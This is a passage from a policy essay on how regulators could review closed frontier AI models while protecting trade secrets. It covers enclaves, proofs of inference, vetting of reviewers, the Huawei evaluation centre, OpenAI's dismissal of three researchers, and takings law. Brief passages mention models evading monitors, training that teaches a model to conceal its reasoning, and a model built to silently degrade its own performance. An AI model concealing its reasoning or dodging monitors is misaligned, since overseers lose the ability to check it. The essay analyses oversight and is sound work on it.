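McCann-Sayles and Verma attribute the whole range to GLM-5.1, but in their breakdown of the results they label only the 33.4 per cent figure as that model's. The times appear to come from a different model.

The slow mode accounts for most of the added time. Normally the software records the hundreds of instructions that produce a token and replays them with a single command. The interpretability tool has to run its own code at each layer, which a replay would skip, so it turns the recording off. The main processor and the graphics processors then have to communicate far more often, over a link that the enclave encrypts. Inspection inside an enclave takes almost five times as long as ordinary serving without one, but even without an enclave, inspection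 takes about three and a half times as long. McCann-Sayles and Verma think that using the slow mode only for the layers under study could reduce the delay.

The demonstration tested whether the method works, but not whether it protects a real secret. GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model that anyone could download, so nobody had a reason to steal it. Its predecessor was released on Hugging Face under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5*. Google's pilot protected a real secret but did not let the reviewers look inside the model. A regulator who wants to inspect a closed model's internals this way would need the method to allow that inspection and protect the secret at the same time, which neither trial tested.

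### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

An enclave can make it harder for a developer to pass a review with one model and release another. A program inside the enclave computes a hash of the weights it has loaded and includes it in the signed report, and the regulator writes the hash into the approval. If the developer's public servers also run in enclaves, each can supply a signed report with the hash of its own weights for comparison with the approved hash. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a similar prototype, which lets users verify that the model they are using passed.

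According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report of a meeting on verification, proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods, and developers have their own reasons to want it, such as detecting tampering by insiders. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a related scheme in 2025, in which a server receives keys only if every stage of its start-up matches an expected measurement, though they described it as only a sketch. For now, companies mostly have ordinary logs to show an auditor, and noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that these do not establish which weights produced a response.

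The hash has to be of the model as released. Developers often compress a model before release by storing its numbers less precisely, which changes the hash and may change the behaviour, so the reviewer should test the compressed version. Even with identical weights, a model can behave differently in use. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable said that the model's performance would silently degrade if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. A reviewer who checked only Fable's weights would have missed this. The approval therefore also has to cover the filters, the hidden instructions and the rules for treating users differently.

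A developer that does not run its public service in enclaves can use less demanding checks. One of these, Activation-DiFR, compresses a model's activations into a small fingerprint. According to MATS, a research training programme, it can detect heavy compression of the weights almost perfectly from two output tokens. But *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that such methods need a checker who holds the weights. A reviewer could run the comparison inside an enclave that holds them, but the check would then rely on hardware again.

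### Proving what a model computed

Cryptographic proofs avoid that reliance, because anyone with an ordinary computer can check them. A checker can verify a huge calculation without repeating it, as a simple case shows. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating this in the usual way takes 10,000³, or a trillion, multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, which takes 3 × 10,000², or 300 million, multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. The developer cannot prepare a false *C* that passes, because it does not know *r* in advance.

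This check still requires the matrices. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random tests, so the checker needs only a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights in advance. The developer publishes the commitment once and then attaches a proof to each answer.

Anthropic built one such system, FlashProve, with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and released it on November 2, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), they tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Preparing the model takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 graphics processor can then prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Proving takes roughly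 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as processing the same text with ordinary software.

That is a great improvement on an earlier system, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's own account as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Proving every reply to every customer would still take far too much computation, but a review would cover far fewer replies. Proving 10,000 test requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about 26 hours, and checking the proofs would take about 47 hours. These rates depend on handling many requests together. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different verification method, reports that proving a single token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds.

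The length limit is a bigger problem than the cost. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, but many transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions. By default, it also checks only one token of each reply, though a looser option checks every token.

A more basic difficulty is that FlashProve doesn't prove what a company normally runs. Ordinary serving uses rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly with the equipment and the number of simultaneous requests. FlashProve instead uses exact integer arithmetic and always picks the likeliest next token. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer version's choice at every position. A low rate of differing tokens is enough to cause this. If 7 per cent of tokens differ, each independently of the others, a 100-token reply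 has less than one chance in 1,000 of matching throughout. Unless the developer agreed to serve the integer version, a regulator who tested it would still need evidence about the version customers use.

Serving the integer version of a model could make the product worse. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, reports that the integer version of one 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original only 86.3 per cent of the time. Two other models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Sable's proofs cover whole replies, including random choices between words, and sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. They take 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model and cost about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

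But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. A large review could require that many, so a regulator who demanded Sable's proofs for a closed model could cause the theft that developers fear. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights but not the architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights. FlashProve's mathematical guarantees also apply to the protocol and don't automatically extend to the fast software that people would run.

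Other researchers reduce the work of proving by checking only samples of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts proving times from minutes to milliseconds this way, relying on statistical regularities in neural networks instead of a full proof. Song's design samples the ordinary decimal computation, which would remove the need for an integer version. At its default setting, a developer could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering this tolerance to a tenth multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. The check should still catch a developer who replaces the whole model, because every part of the computation would then be wrong. The design is at an early stage, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took seven and a half minutes on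 a graphics processor.

### Computing together without a trusted machine

Secure multi-party computation would let the developer and the reviewer run a model jointly, without a special chip, while each kept its data secret. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* traces the idea to a puzzle Andrew Yao posed in 1982, in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth.

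One common method splits every secret number into random shares. A weight of 7 might become 52 on the developer's computer and −45 on the reviewer's. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds its own shares, and adding the two totals gives the answer. Multiplication requires the computers to exchange messages, and comparing two numbers takes even more messages. A large language model performs billions of operations for each token, so these messages become the main source of delay.

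*Auditor in a box* warns that the computing and communication overhead can be prohibitive, and that someone has to specify every calculation formally. The method also doesn't show that the developer supplied the right weights, which would take a cryptographic commitment and further proofs. For most binding reviews of large models, an enclave would be the better choice, even though it requires some reliance on its maker.

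### How far to trust the hardware

Security researchers have broken the hardware protection of commercial enclaves. Manufacturers also exclude some attacks from their security guarantees. Nvidia's description of the H100's protection, which noze quotes, excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters most when the enclave is in the developer's building, because the developer has unlimited time alone with the machine that holds the reviewer's questions. At a neutral site, both sides can watch who has physical access to the machine.

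Song objects that an enclave merely moves trust to the chip maker's keys and software. That is true, but the chip maker usually has less to gain from a particular release than the developer does. A regulator who cannot trust the chip maker either could use the design in MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which does not need chips that both sides trust. Devices on the network record the data passing through, and inspectors later re-run a random sample of the records on isolated machines. The inspection site would then need the weights, so its security would matter as much as the developer's.

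### Secrets in the outputs

An enclave cannot protect information that the parties have agreed to let out. Suppose a reviewer takes away one four-byte score for each of 3,000 tests, or 12,000 bytes in all. Copying 744 gigabytes of weights that way would take 62 million reviews. But 12,000 bytes is enough for about four pages of text, so a reviewer's program with access to training code could be written to hide a description of a training method in its scores. A developer can reduce this risk by inspecting the program, rounding the scores or releasing only a pass or fail.

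Binding review can't easily rely on a bare pass or fail result, because a developer contesting a refusal needs to see which questions its model failed. The reviewer can't safely reuse questions the developer has seen. One compromise is to show the developer only the questions that decided the outcome and replace those before the next review. On dangerous subjects, even those questions may be too sensitive to disclose, and an appeal body's own experts would have to examine them instead.

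### Evidence that an enclave cannot hold

Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether the developer gave it complete or truthful records. A program could search a million training transcripts in an enclave for attempts to evade a monitor and correctly report finding none, even though the developer had left out the month when the model made such attempts.

A program also finds only what its author thought to look for. The Hugging Face investigators misunderstood PHASEONE until they had more data and had talked further with OpenAI, and a fixed search would have repeated their mistake. *Auditor in a box* discusses putting a trusted AI model inside the protected machine, where it could read confidential documents and release only its conclusions. The reviewer could then ask more open-ended questions, but would have to trust the model's judgement without seeing the documents behind it.

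Decisions about training are even harder to review through an enclave. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research proposes that outside assessors go through every significant change during a training run and ask what staff had noticed and how they responded. If staff repeatedly react to alarming reasoning by training the model on more agreeable examples, each correction may look sensible, but together they may teach the model to conceal its reasoning. An enclave could hold a list of the changes, but the reviewer has to talk to staff to learn why they made them or whether anyone felt able to object.

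## Choosing and vetting the reviewers

An enclave can stop a reviewer from copying a model, but a reviewer who has read training records and questioned staff will remember what they learned. Keeping that knowledge secret depends on the reviewer's honesty and on whom else they work for, now or later. Governments have long vetted people who handle state secrets. A developer might reasonably want reviewers vetted too, though that would settle only some of its worries.

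### What a security clearance checks

A security clearance is a government's decision to trust someone with classified information. Investigators look into the applicant's criminal record, debts, drug and alcohol use, foreign contacts and past handling of secrets. For higher-level clearances, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. They look for anything that might lead the applicant to betray a secret or expose them to bribery or blackmail.

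In both the United States and Britain, people cannot apply for a security clearance themselves and must be sponsored by a government body or a company approved for classified work. A nonprofit reviewer would therefore usually need a government contract or an agency willing to sponsor its staff. The United States generally clears only its own citizens, and Britain normally expects years of residence, so many capable AI researchers would be ineligible.

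Security clearances can take months. A 2004 US law set a target average of 60 days for most clearances, but Top Secret, the highest of the three main levels, has commonly taken six months to a year in recent years. In Britain the highest common level is Developed Vetting, which members of the intelligence services must hold. It typically takes six months, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, which covers a British inspection centre whose staff all need it. That is more than six times the 20 business days that evaluators often want for a whole review, so a regulator would have to clear a pool of reviewers well before any particular model was ready.

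A security clearance does not entitle its holder to see a company's trade secrets, which requires the company's consent or a separate legal power. Even to see state secrets, the holder must need the information for their work. Vetting officers examine an applicant's finances mainly for signs of vulnerability or unexplained wealth, so a modest shareholding in a rival AI developer, or a plan to join that rival next year, would not normally count against the applicant. A clearance also does not guarantee discretion. Jack Teixeira, a US Air National Guardsman, held a Top Secret clearance when he posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023.

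Hurel and colleagues suggest screening reviewers' staff as one protection against model theft, and make developers and reviewers jointly responsible for it. They also suggest that developers give reviewers different levels of access depending on their clearance or the scope of their work. That may suit a voluntary review, but in a binding one the developer could use a clearance requirement to keep a critical reviewer away from material that isn't classified. The regulator should therefore decide which parts of the work need people with clearance.

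### Classified tests of nuclear and biological knowledge

Some reviews require reviewers with security clearances. To judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a reviewer needs to know the right answers, and governments keep many of them classified. The US government treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A model's correct answer could therefore be classified even if the model derived it from public sources. A reviewer without a clearance might not recognise that the answer is correct. Even a cleared reviewer could not explain it to any of the developer's engineers who lack clearances.

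Anthropic has dealt with part of this problem by working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In 2024 the agency tested a Claude model in a Top Secret environment. NNSA later wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's technical staff, who used it to build a filter to pick out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

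That works when both sides want the same filter. It would be harder if NNSA or another agency could block a release, because the developer would want to dispute the result and its staff might not be cleared to read the evidence. A developer could prepare by getting clearances for a few engineers and a lawyer. The appeal body would need cleared members too. Even this may not be enough if the only engineer who understands the disputed part of the model is a foreign national. The cleared staff would then have to question that engineer without revealing why they were asking.

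Classified tests also restrict where the model can run. An agency cannot send classified questions to ordinary commercial servers, so the developer has to put the model on an approved classified system. This usually requires a second copy of the weights, which adds risk.

In biology, the line between classified and public knowledge is less clear. Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen is unclassified, and is either published or known to university scientists. SecureBio's staff can test a model on this material without clearances, and the developer's staff can read the results. But a government may hold classified assessments of which steps have stopped past attackers, and these would help a reviewer tell an alarming answer from a merely technical one. One solution is for private specialists to run most of the tests and for cleared officials to run a smaller,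 separate set. The private specialists would still need careful vetting, since an unclassified recipe can do as much harm as a classified one.

### The Huawei centre

Britain has tried giving security-cleared staff access to a company's most closely guarded technical secrets. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the government and Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Officials were concerned about Huawei's role in important national networks. The centre's staff look for security flaws in the company's equipment and source code.

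Huawei owns the centre. It belonged to the company's British subsidiary until November 2020, when Huawei moved it into a separate Huawei-owned company because US trade sanctions on the subsidiary were making it hard to obtain testing tools. The centre works within a budget agreed with Huawei, and its managing director needs a letter from Huawei delegating authority over money, hiring and purchasing.

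The government controls much of the rest. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsors the staff's security clearances and approves the programme of work. GCHQ leads the appointment of senior managers. An oversight board has supervised the centre since 2014. The head of the NCSC chairs the board, and a Huawei executive is deputy chair. The board decides by consensus, but GCHQ can make the final decision if members disagree. Each year, cleared auditors from Ernst & Young check whether the centre is operating independently of Huawei's headquarters.

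New recruits work under escort until they get their clearance. In its *Annual Report 2019*, the board said that the need for clearance had ruled out a significant number of potential recruits, and one person had failed vetting after starting work and had to leave. By November 2018 all the staff had moved into a new building, which both the government and Huawei had approved. Huawei was satisfied that the building was secure enough to hold all its source code. If a developer is asked to let reviewers work at a neutral site, it could demand a similar right to inspect the site.

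The centre's conclusions became more critical over time. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board was content that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been sufficiently reduced, but by its report on 2017–18 it could give only "limited assurance" of this. One reason was that the centre's staff had the source code but could not routinely confirm that the products they tested were the ones in British networks. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) attributes this to the way Huawei built its software.

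According to the board's *Annual Report 2020*, the centre had by then matched the code it inspected to the deployed software for eight product builds. It also had to analyse five versions of a single 5G base station across four network operators, and found serious flaws in equipment that customers' devices connect to directly. In fixing those flaws, Huawei introduced another major one. The NCSC then required the company to rewrite the code, so in this instance the inspection led to a binding order.

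In response to the 2019 report, Huawei (2019) said the findings confirmed that its equipment had no "backdoors", meaning deliberate hidden ways in. The NCSC made a narrower statement in the 2020 report, saying it did not believe that the defects it had found resulted from interference by the Chinese state. If inspectors cannot match all the code to the deployed products, they cannot rule out something hidden in the unmatched part.

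The centre offers some encouragement for AI review. Huawei's ownership did not prevent harsh public findings, which every board member, including Huawei's representatives, agreed to. The centre normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but it could delay giving Huawei full details of a flaw of national importance, and did so in 2019. An AI reviewer who finds a way round the safeguards of several developers' models might need a similar power.

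In 2020, six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested from Huawei arrived later than agreed, and auditors had found late deliveries in earlier years too. A contractual matter also limited which products the NCSC could choose for the centre to examine. Neither problem seems to have done great damage, but a developer awaiting permission for a release could deliberately delay deliveries or limit what reviewers examine.

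The centre provides little evidence on leaks. The 2021 report mentions no leak of Huawei's source code, but Ernst & Young's audit did not cover who could enter the building or log in to its computers. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reports that the government has not published an annual report since 2021, so the public can no longer follow the centre's work.

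The centre supplied evidence to those who could approve or ban Huawei's equipment, but never had that power itself. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain new Huawei products, because new US trade rules would affect whether it and the centre could provide enough assurance about them. An AI regulator could adopt the same principle and refuse permission when reviewers cannot establish that a model is safe, without having to prove that it is dangerous.

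### Conflicts of interest and the supply of reviewers

The Huawei centre's staff had security clearance, and the centre had to protect only one company's secrets from that company's rivals. AI reviewers may work for several competing developers, in succession or at the same time, and may be looking for their next job at one of them. The companies also choose their reviewers, which worries some experts, Reuters reports. A regulator could instead choose reviewers from its own list and let the developer object to anyone with a specific conflict of interest. The developer could then neither select a friendly reviewer nor be forced to admit a competitor's adviser.

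The list of eligible reviewers would be short. The Huawei centre employed 39 people at the end of 2020 to examine one supplier's products, and its board expected trouble hiring more because demand for security specialists exceeded supply. Covering Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with embedded teams of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, would take 30 people. They would need to understand frontier models well enough to find what the developers missed, and most employers seeking that expertise are the developers.

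The companies have discussed a ban on reviewing two rivals at once. If it applied to whole organisations, the ban would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. If only four organisations were good enough to review five developers, one developer would have no reviewer. The other four would each have a reviewer with no other client in the industry, and that reviewer might hesitate to offend the company that pays it. A ban that applied only to individuals would have fewer drawbacks. METR could keep a separate team at each company, and a small group of senior staff could compare the teams' conclusions without seeing the underlying code.

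But this rule prevents less leakage than it appears to, because a reviewer can leave Anthropic's offices on a Friday and start at OpenAI's on Monday, still remembering what they saw. To protect training methods, the rule needs to require a gap between assignments.

**A waiting period before joining a competitor** deals with the same problem when a reviewer changes jobs. Its length should depend on what the reviewer saw. A training method may stay valuable for months or a few years, so a year's wait would cover much of its useful life. Someone who only tested a model's hacking ability through an ordinary interface may have learned nothing a rival could use, and should not have to wait.

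Suppose reviewers serve for two years and must then wait a year before they join or review a competitor of the company they reviewed. With 30 posts, 15 reviewers would finish each year, so 15 former reviewers would be waiting at any time. If every reviewer's next post involved a competitor, keeping all 30 posts filled would take at least 45 people. Recruitment could be a bigger problem, because a talented 28-year-old may not take a job that bars them from the best-paid employers in the field for a year afterwards. Paying people while they wait would help, but the money should come from a fund to which all developers contribute, so that nobody depends on the company they have just reviewed.

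Hurel and colleagues suggest non-compete clauses to protect intellectual property. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, voids most such clauses, so a developer there may not be able to rely on an ordinary contract. A waiting period before a reviewer can join a competitor might have to come from legislation or the terms of a public appointment.

A separate rule should cover reviewers who later join the company they reviewed. They already know its secrets, so the danger is that the prospect of a job made them lenient during the review. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. A similar wait is easier to justify when a reviewer can block a release, because a single favourable decision may be worth far more to the developer than the reviewer's salary would cost.

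**Limits on shareholding** are usually the easiest of these rules to meet, because most people can sell their shares. Former employees of a developer, who are some of the best-qualified reviewers, may find it harder because they often hold shares in a private company that they can't sell freely. A regulator could let them review other developers after a waiting period, but they would still have a financial interest in the outcome, because one developer's success or failure can affect the value of its rivals' shares. Placing the shares with an independent trustee doesn't remove that interest if the reviewer knows what the trustee holds.

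Limits on reviewers' investments should exempt broad funds. If a developer makes up 5 per cent of a fund and a favourable decision raises the developer's share price by 10 per cent, the fund rises by half a per cent. A reviewer with $100,000 in the fund would gain $500, and few people would risk their careers for that. The same $100,000 held directly in the developer's shares would gain $10,000. A reviewer who bet on the share price falling could profit from a refusal, so the limits should cover such bets, as well as investments held by a reviewer's partner.

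AI review could copy a simpler rule from the Huawei board, whose members included competing telecoms operators. A member with a real or apparent commercial conflict had to leave the discussion, and the secretariat kept each operator's commercially sensitive information from the others. Where qualified people are scarce, excluding someone from one decision loses less expertise than excluding them from all reviews.

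### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Rules for reviewers don't cover the company employees they talk to. In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. Korbak was the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response to that attack.

OpenAI says it dismissed them after a thorough investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had made public. The company told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the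 company's commitment to safety*). It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it remained forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It said it generally keeps individual employment matters private, and it has not published the evidence.

The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says a company representative told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the researchers' letter, quoted by the Financial Express, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive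 details from material before sharing it.

Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff did not act when she asked them to remove her access. She says she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. The three also deny leaking information to a news outlet about new model designs that are harder to monitor.

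Outsiders can't decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have evidence that the researchers left out and that it has legal or personal reasons to withhold. Or the researchers may be right that the stated reasons were a pretext. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz leans towards the researchers because of OpenAI's record, but accepts that the company might have good reasons it cannot easily share. Somebody may also have broken a policy while believing they were following it. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, while OpenAI calls the policies clear.

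Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers fear the dismissals have discouraged open discussion of safety. An engineer who doesn't know which conversation with METR could get them fired will probably say as little as possible. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued openness between its researchers and outside safety groups. The letter also asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with those groups.

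### Written rules for employees

Such rules should tell an engineer what to do when a reviewer asks a question and no manager or lawyer is in the room. They could take this form:

| What the reviewer asks about | What the employee may do |
|---|---|
| Anything within the written scope of the review, such as how a test works or what happened in an incident | Answer freely, in speech or in writing |
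| Training methods or model design outside that scope | Ask a named colleague, who must reply within two working days. The reviewer learns of any refusal |
| Passwords, customer data or legal advice | Decline, and tell the reviewer whom to ask |
| Suspected concealment from the reviewer or regulator | Go directly to the reviewer or regulator without asking the company |

The second row needs worked examples, because most disputes will arise there. An instruction like "Remove sensitive details before sharing" does little to help staff decide whether the name of a training task is sensitive. A developer could publish a short list of real questions from past reviews with the approved answers, and add to it whenever a new kind of question comes up. During an emergency, when policies may change daily, staff should get dated, written notice of each change, and the company should judge their conduct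 by the version in force at the time.

Clear rules would also help the developer. If an employee gave a reviewer a customer's data, the company could cite the rule and dismiss the employee without appearing to punish candour. Rules on talking to reviewers would not have settled Wang's case, which by her account was about access to an inbox. A written record of her request to remove that access might have settled it.

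Binding review should also protect employees who talk to reviewers, because a developer could weaken a case against it by removing the employee who best understands the evidence. Before dismissing someone over what they told a reviewer, the company should have to give its reasons in writing to the employee and to an independent person who can see the confidential evidence. In urgent cases, it could suspend the employee's access first. The reviewer should also be able to keep questioning anyone who leaves during a review, even if they signed a confidentiality agreement when they left.

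## Protecting trade secrets by law when disclosure is compulsory

When a trade secret has to be revealed, it might lose its legal protection, or the regulator might publish it. American courts have dealt with both risks in disputes over pesticides, tobacco and AI training data. Their rulings depend heavily on what the government promised before the disclosure.

### Secrets shared in confidence

A trade secret keeps its legal protection when its owner shares it with people who have a duty to keep it confidential. Companies share secrets with employees, suppliers and lawyers on this basis. The owner loses this protection by publishing the secret or telling someone who has no such duty, as the Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the leading American case on secrets that companies give to regulators.

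A reviewer should accept a duty of confidentiality before seeing any of the developer's material. A statute can extend that duty beyond those who sign a contract, to the reviewer's subcontractors, the regulator's staff and anyone who hears an appeal.

AI developers have more to lose from compulsory disclosure than most companies. Musser (2026) points out in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, whereas a mathematical process produces model weights. Patents do not cover abstract ideas, and much of what makes one model better than another is data selection and know-how that nobody could define in a patent application. A developer that loses trade secret protection for these assets may have no other legal right to them.

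US law protects employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. A private reviewer such as METR is neither, so an engineer who took the same concern to METR might still face a lawsuit. A statute that created binding review could extend the protection to disclosures made to approved reviewers.

### What the government promised Monsanto

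Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling them in the United States. To do so, it submitted health, safety and environmental data that had cost it more than $23.6 million to produce. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to publish much of this kind of data and to use one company's data when judging a rival's application. Monsanto sued under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

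The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property of this kind. Whether the government had taken it depended on when Monsanto submitted the data, because the law had changed twice.

| Date of submission | What the law said at the time | Would publishing the secret, or using it for a rival, be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about disclosing safety data or using it for other applications | No |
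| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The agency could not publish trade secrets, or use them for a rival without the owner's consent | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From October 1, 1978 | The agency could publish most safety data and, after a period of exclusive use, rely on it for rivals | No |

Monsanto's loss might have been the same in all three periods, but the court distinguished them by whether the company had good reason to expect secrecy when it handed the data over, which the justices called a "reasonable investment-backed expectation". Between 1972 and 1978 Monsanto had such a reason, because the government had explicitly guaranteed confidentiality. A separate law made it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, but the justices did not treat that law as a promise of confidentiality, because Congress could always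 authorise disclosure later.

The Supreme Court left the law in place, even for the data Monsanto had submitted under the guarantee. Monsanto first had to go to arbitration over what rivals should pay for using the data, and could then claim any shortfall from the government. A developer that challenged a similar federal AI law might likewise win compensation but be unable to stop the disclosure.

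The case forces legislators to choose whether a review law should promise developers continued secrecy. Musser suggests that refusing to promise it would make a later takings claim less likely to succeed. But developers object to binding review partly because they fear disclosure, and a refusal would confirm that fear. The 1978 pesticide law offers a compromise. It opened most safety data to the public but protected manufacturing processes, unless the agency found disclosure necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It also barred the agency from giving data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. An AI law could similarly let a regulator disclose that a model helped testers break into a network, while protecting the training method that gave the model that ability.

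The law should also say whether a regulator may use one developer's secrets when judging another. Suppose reviewers learn of one company's new method for detecting models that evade their monitors, and the regulator then refuses to approve a rival's model unless the rival uses that method. The rival would gain a method it had not paid to develop, which is close to Monsanto's complaint. The regulator could avoid this by requiring a certain detection rate and letting each developer find its own method.

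### The tobacco ingredient lists

In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand, in descending order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies had spent millions of dollars on their formulas and had tried and failed to work out one another's from the finished products. The state did not dispute that publishing the lists would probably destroy the formulas' secrecy.

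The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). The two judges in the majority gave different reasons, which makes the decision a weak guide to future cases. In the lead opinion, Judge Torruella weighed the companies' expectations, their likely losses and the nature of the state's action. He objected most to the state's action, because the state could destroy a valuable secret by showing only that publication might do some good.

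Massachusetts had never promised the companies secrecy, so it argued that its position resembled the EPA's after 1978. Torruella disagreed for two reasons. The tobacco companies had sued before submitting anything, whereas Monsanto had submitted its data knowing the terms. Monsanto had also received valuable benefits in return, a registration and a period of exclusive use, while Massachusetts offered only permission to keep selling a legal product.

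Texas also required an ingredient list for each brand but forbade publication of anything that counted as a trade secret. The companies that fought publication in Massachusetts for six years complied with the Texas law and never challenged it. A binding review law that sends secrets only to reviewers with a duty of confidence is much closer to the Texas law than to the Massachusetts one.

A developer could still argue that selling an AI model is a right and not a government benefit, so the state cannot demand secrets in exchange. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it refused to extend the Monsanto ruling to a scheme that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A regulator would reply that a model able to break into computer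 networks has more in common with a pesticide. That comparison is probably the better one for the most capable models, but it would be less convincing for a law that covered every chatbot.

Embedding reviewers in a developer's offices could be challenged as a taking of property because they occupy the premises as well as learn trade secrets. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms. But the court said that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings if the government required access as a condition of a permit and the access was proportionate to the risk. A law would have the best chance of surviving such a challenge if it made entry a condition of permission to train or release a model, and limited entry to what the decision on permission required.

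### xAI and California's training-data law

The first AI case to test these arguments concerns public disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, claiming among other things that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation.

On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training disclosure law while xAI's case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the twelve topics that a developer's summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it first used them. The developer can give the number of data points as a general range. According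 to Musser, xAI had not shown that disclosing such high-level information would threaten any actual secret. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. It also identifies a better argument for xAI, that the law covers systems developers built and released before they had any notice of it.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The court had recently considered a similar claim in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), about an Oregon law that allows the state to publish drug makers' trade secrets when the public interest requires it. The judges rejected the takings challenge to the law as a whole. One of them, Judge Bea, reasoned that Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception,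 so companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy there. PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's association, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that under it drug makers could never bring a takings claim. That is the losing side's reading.

Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on November 18. They had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

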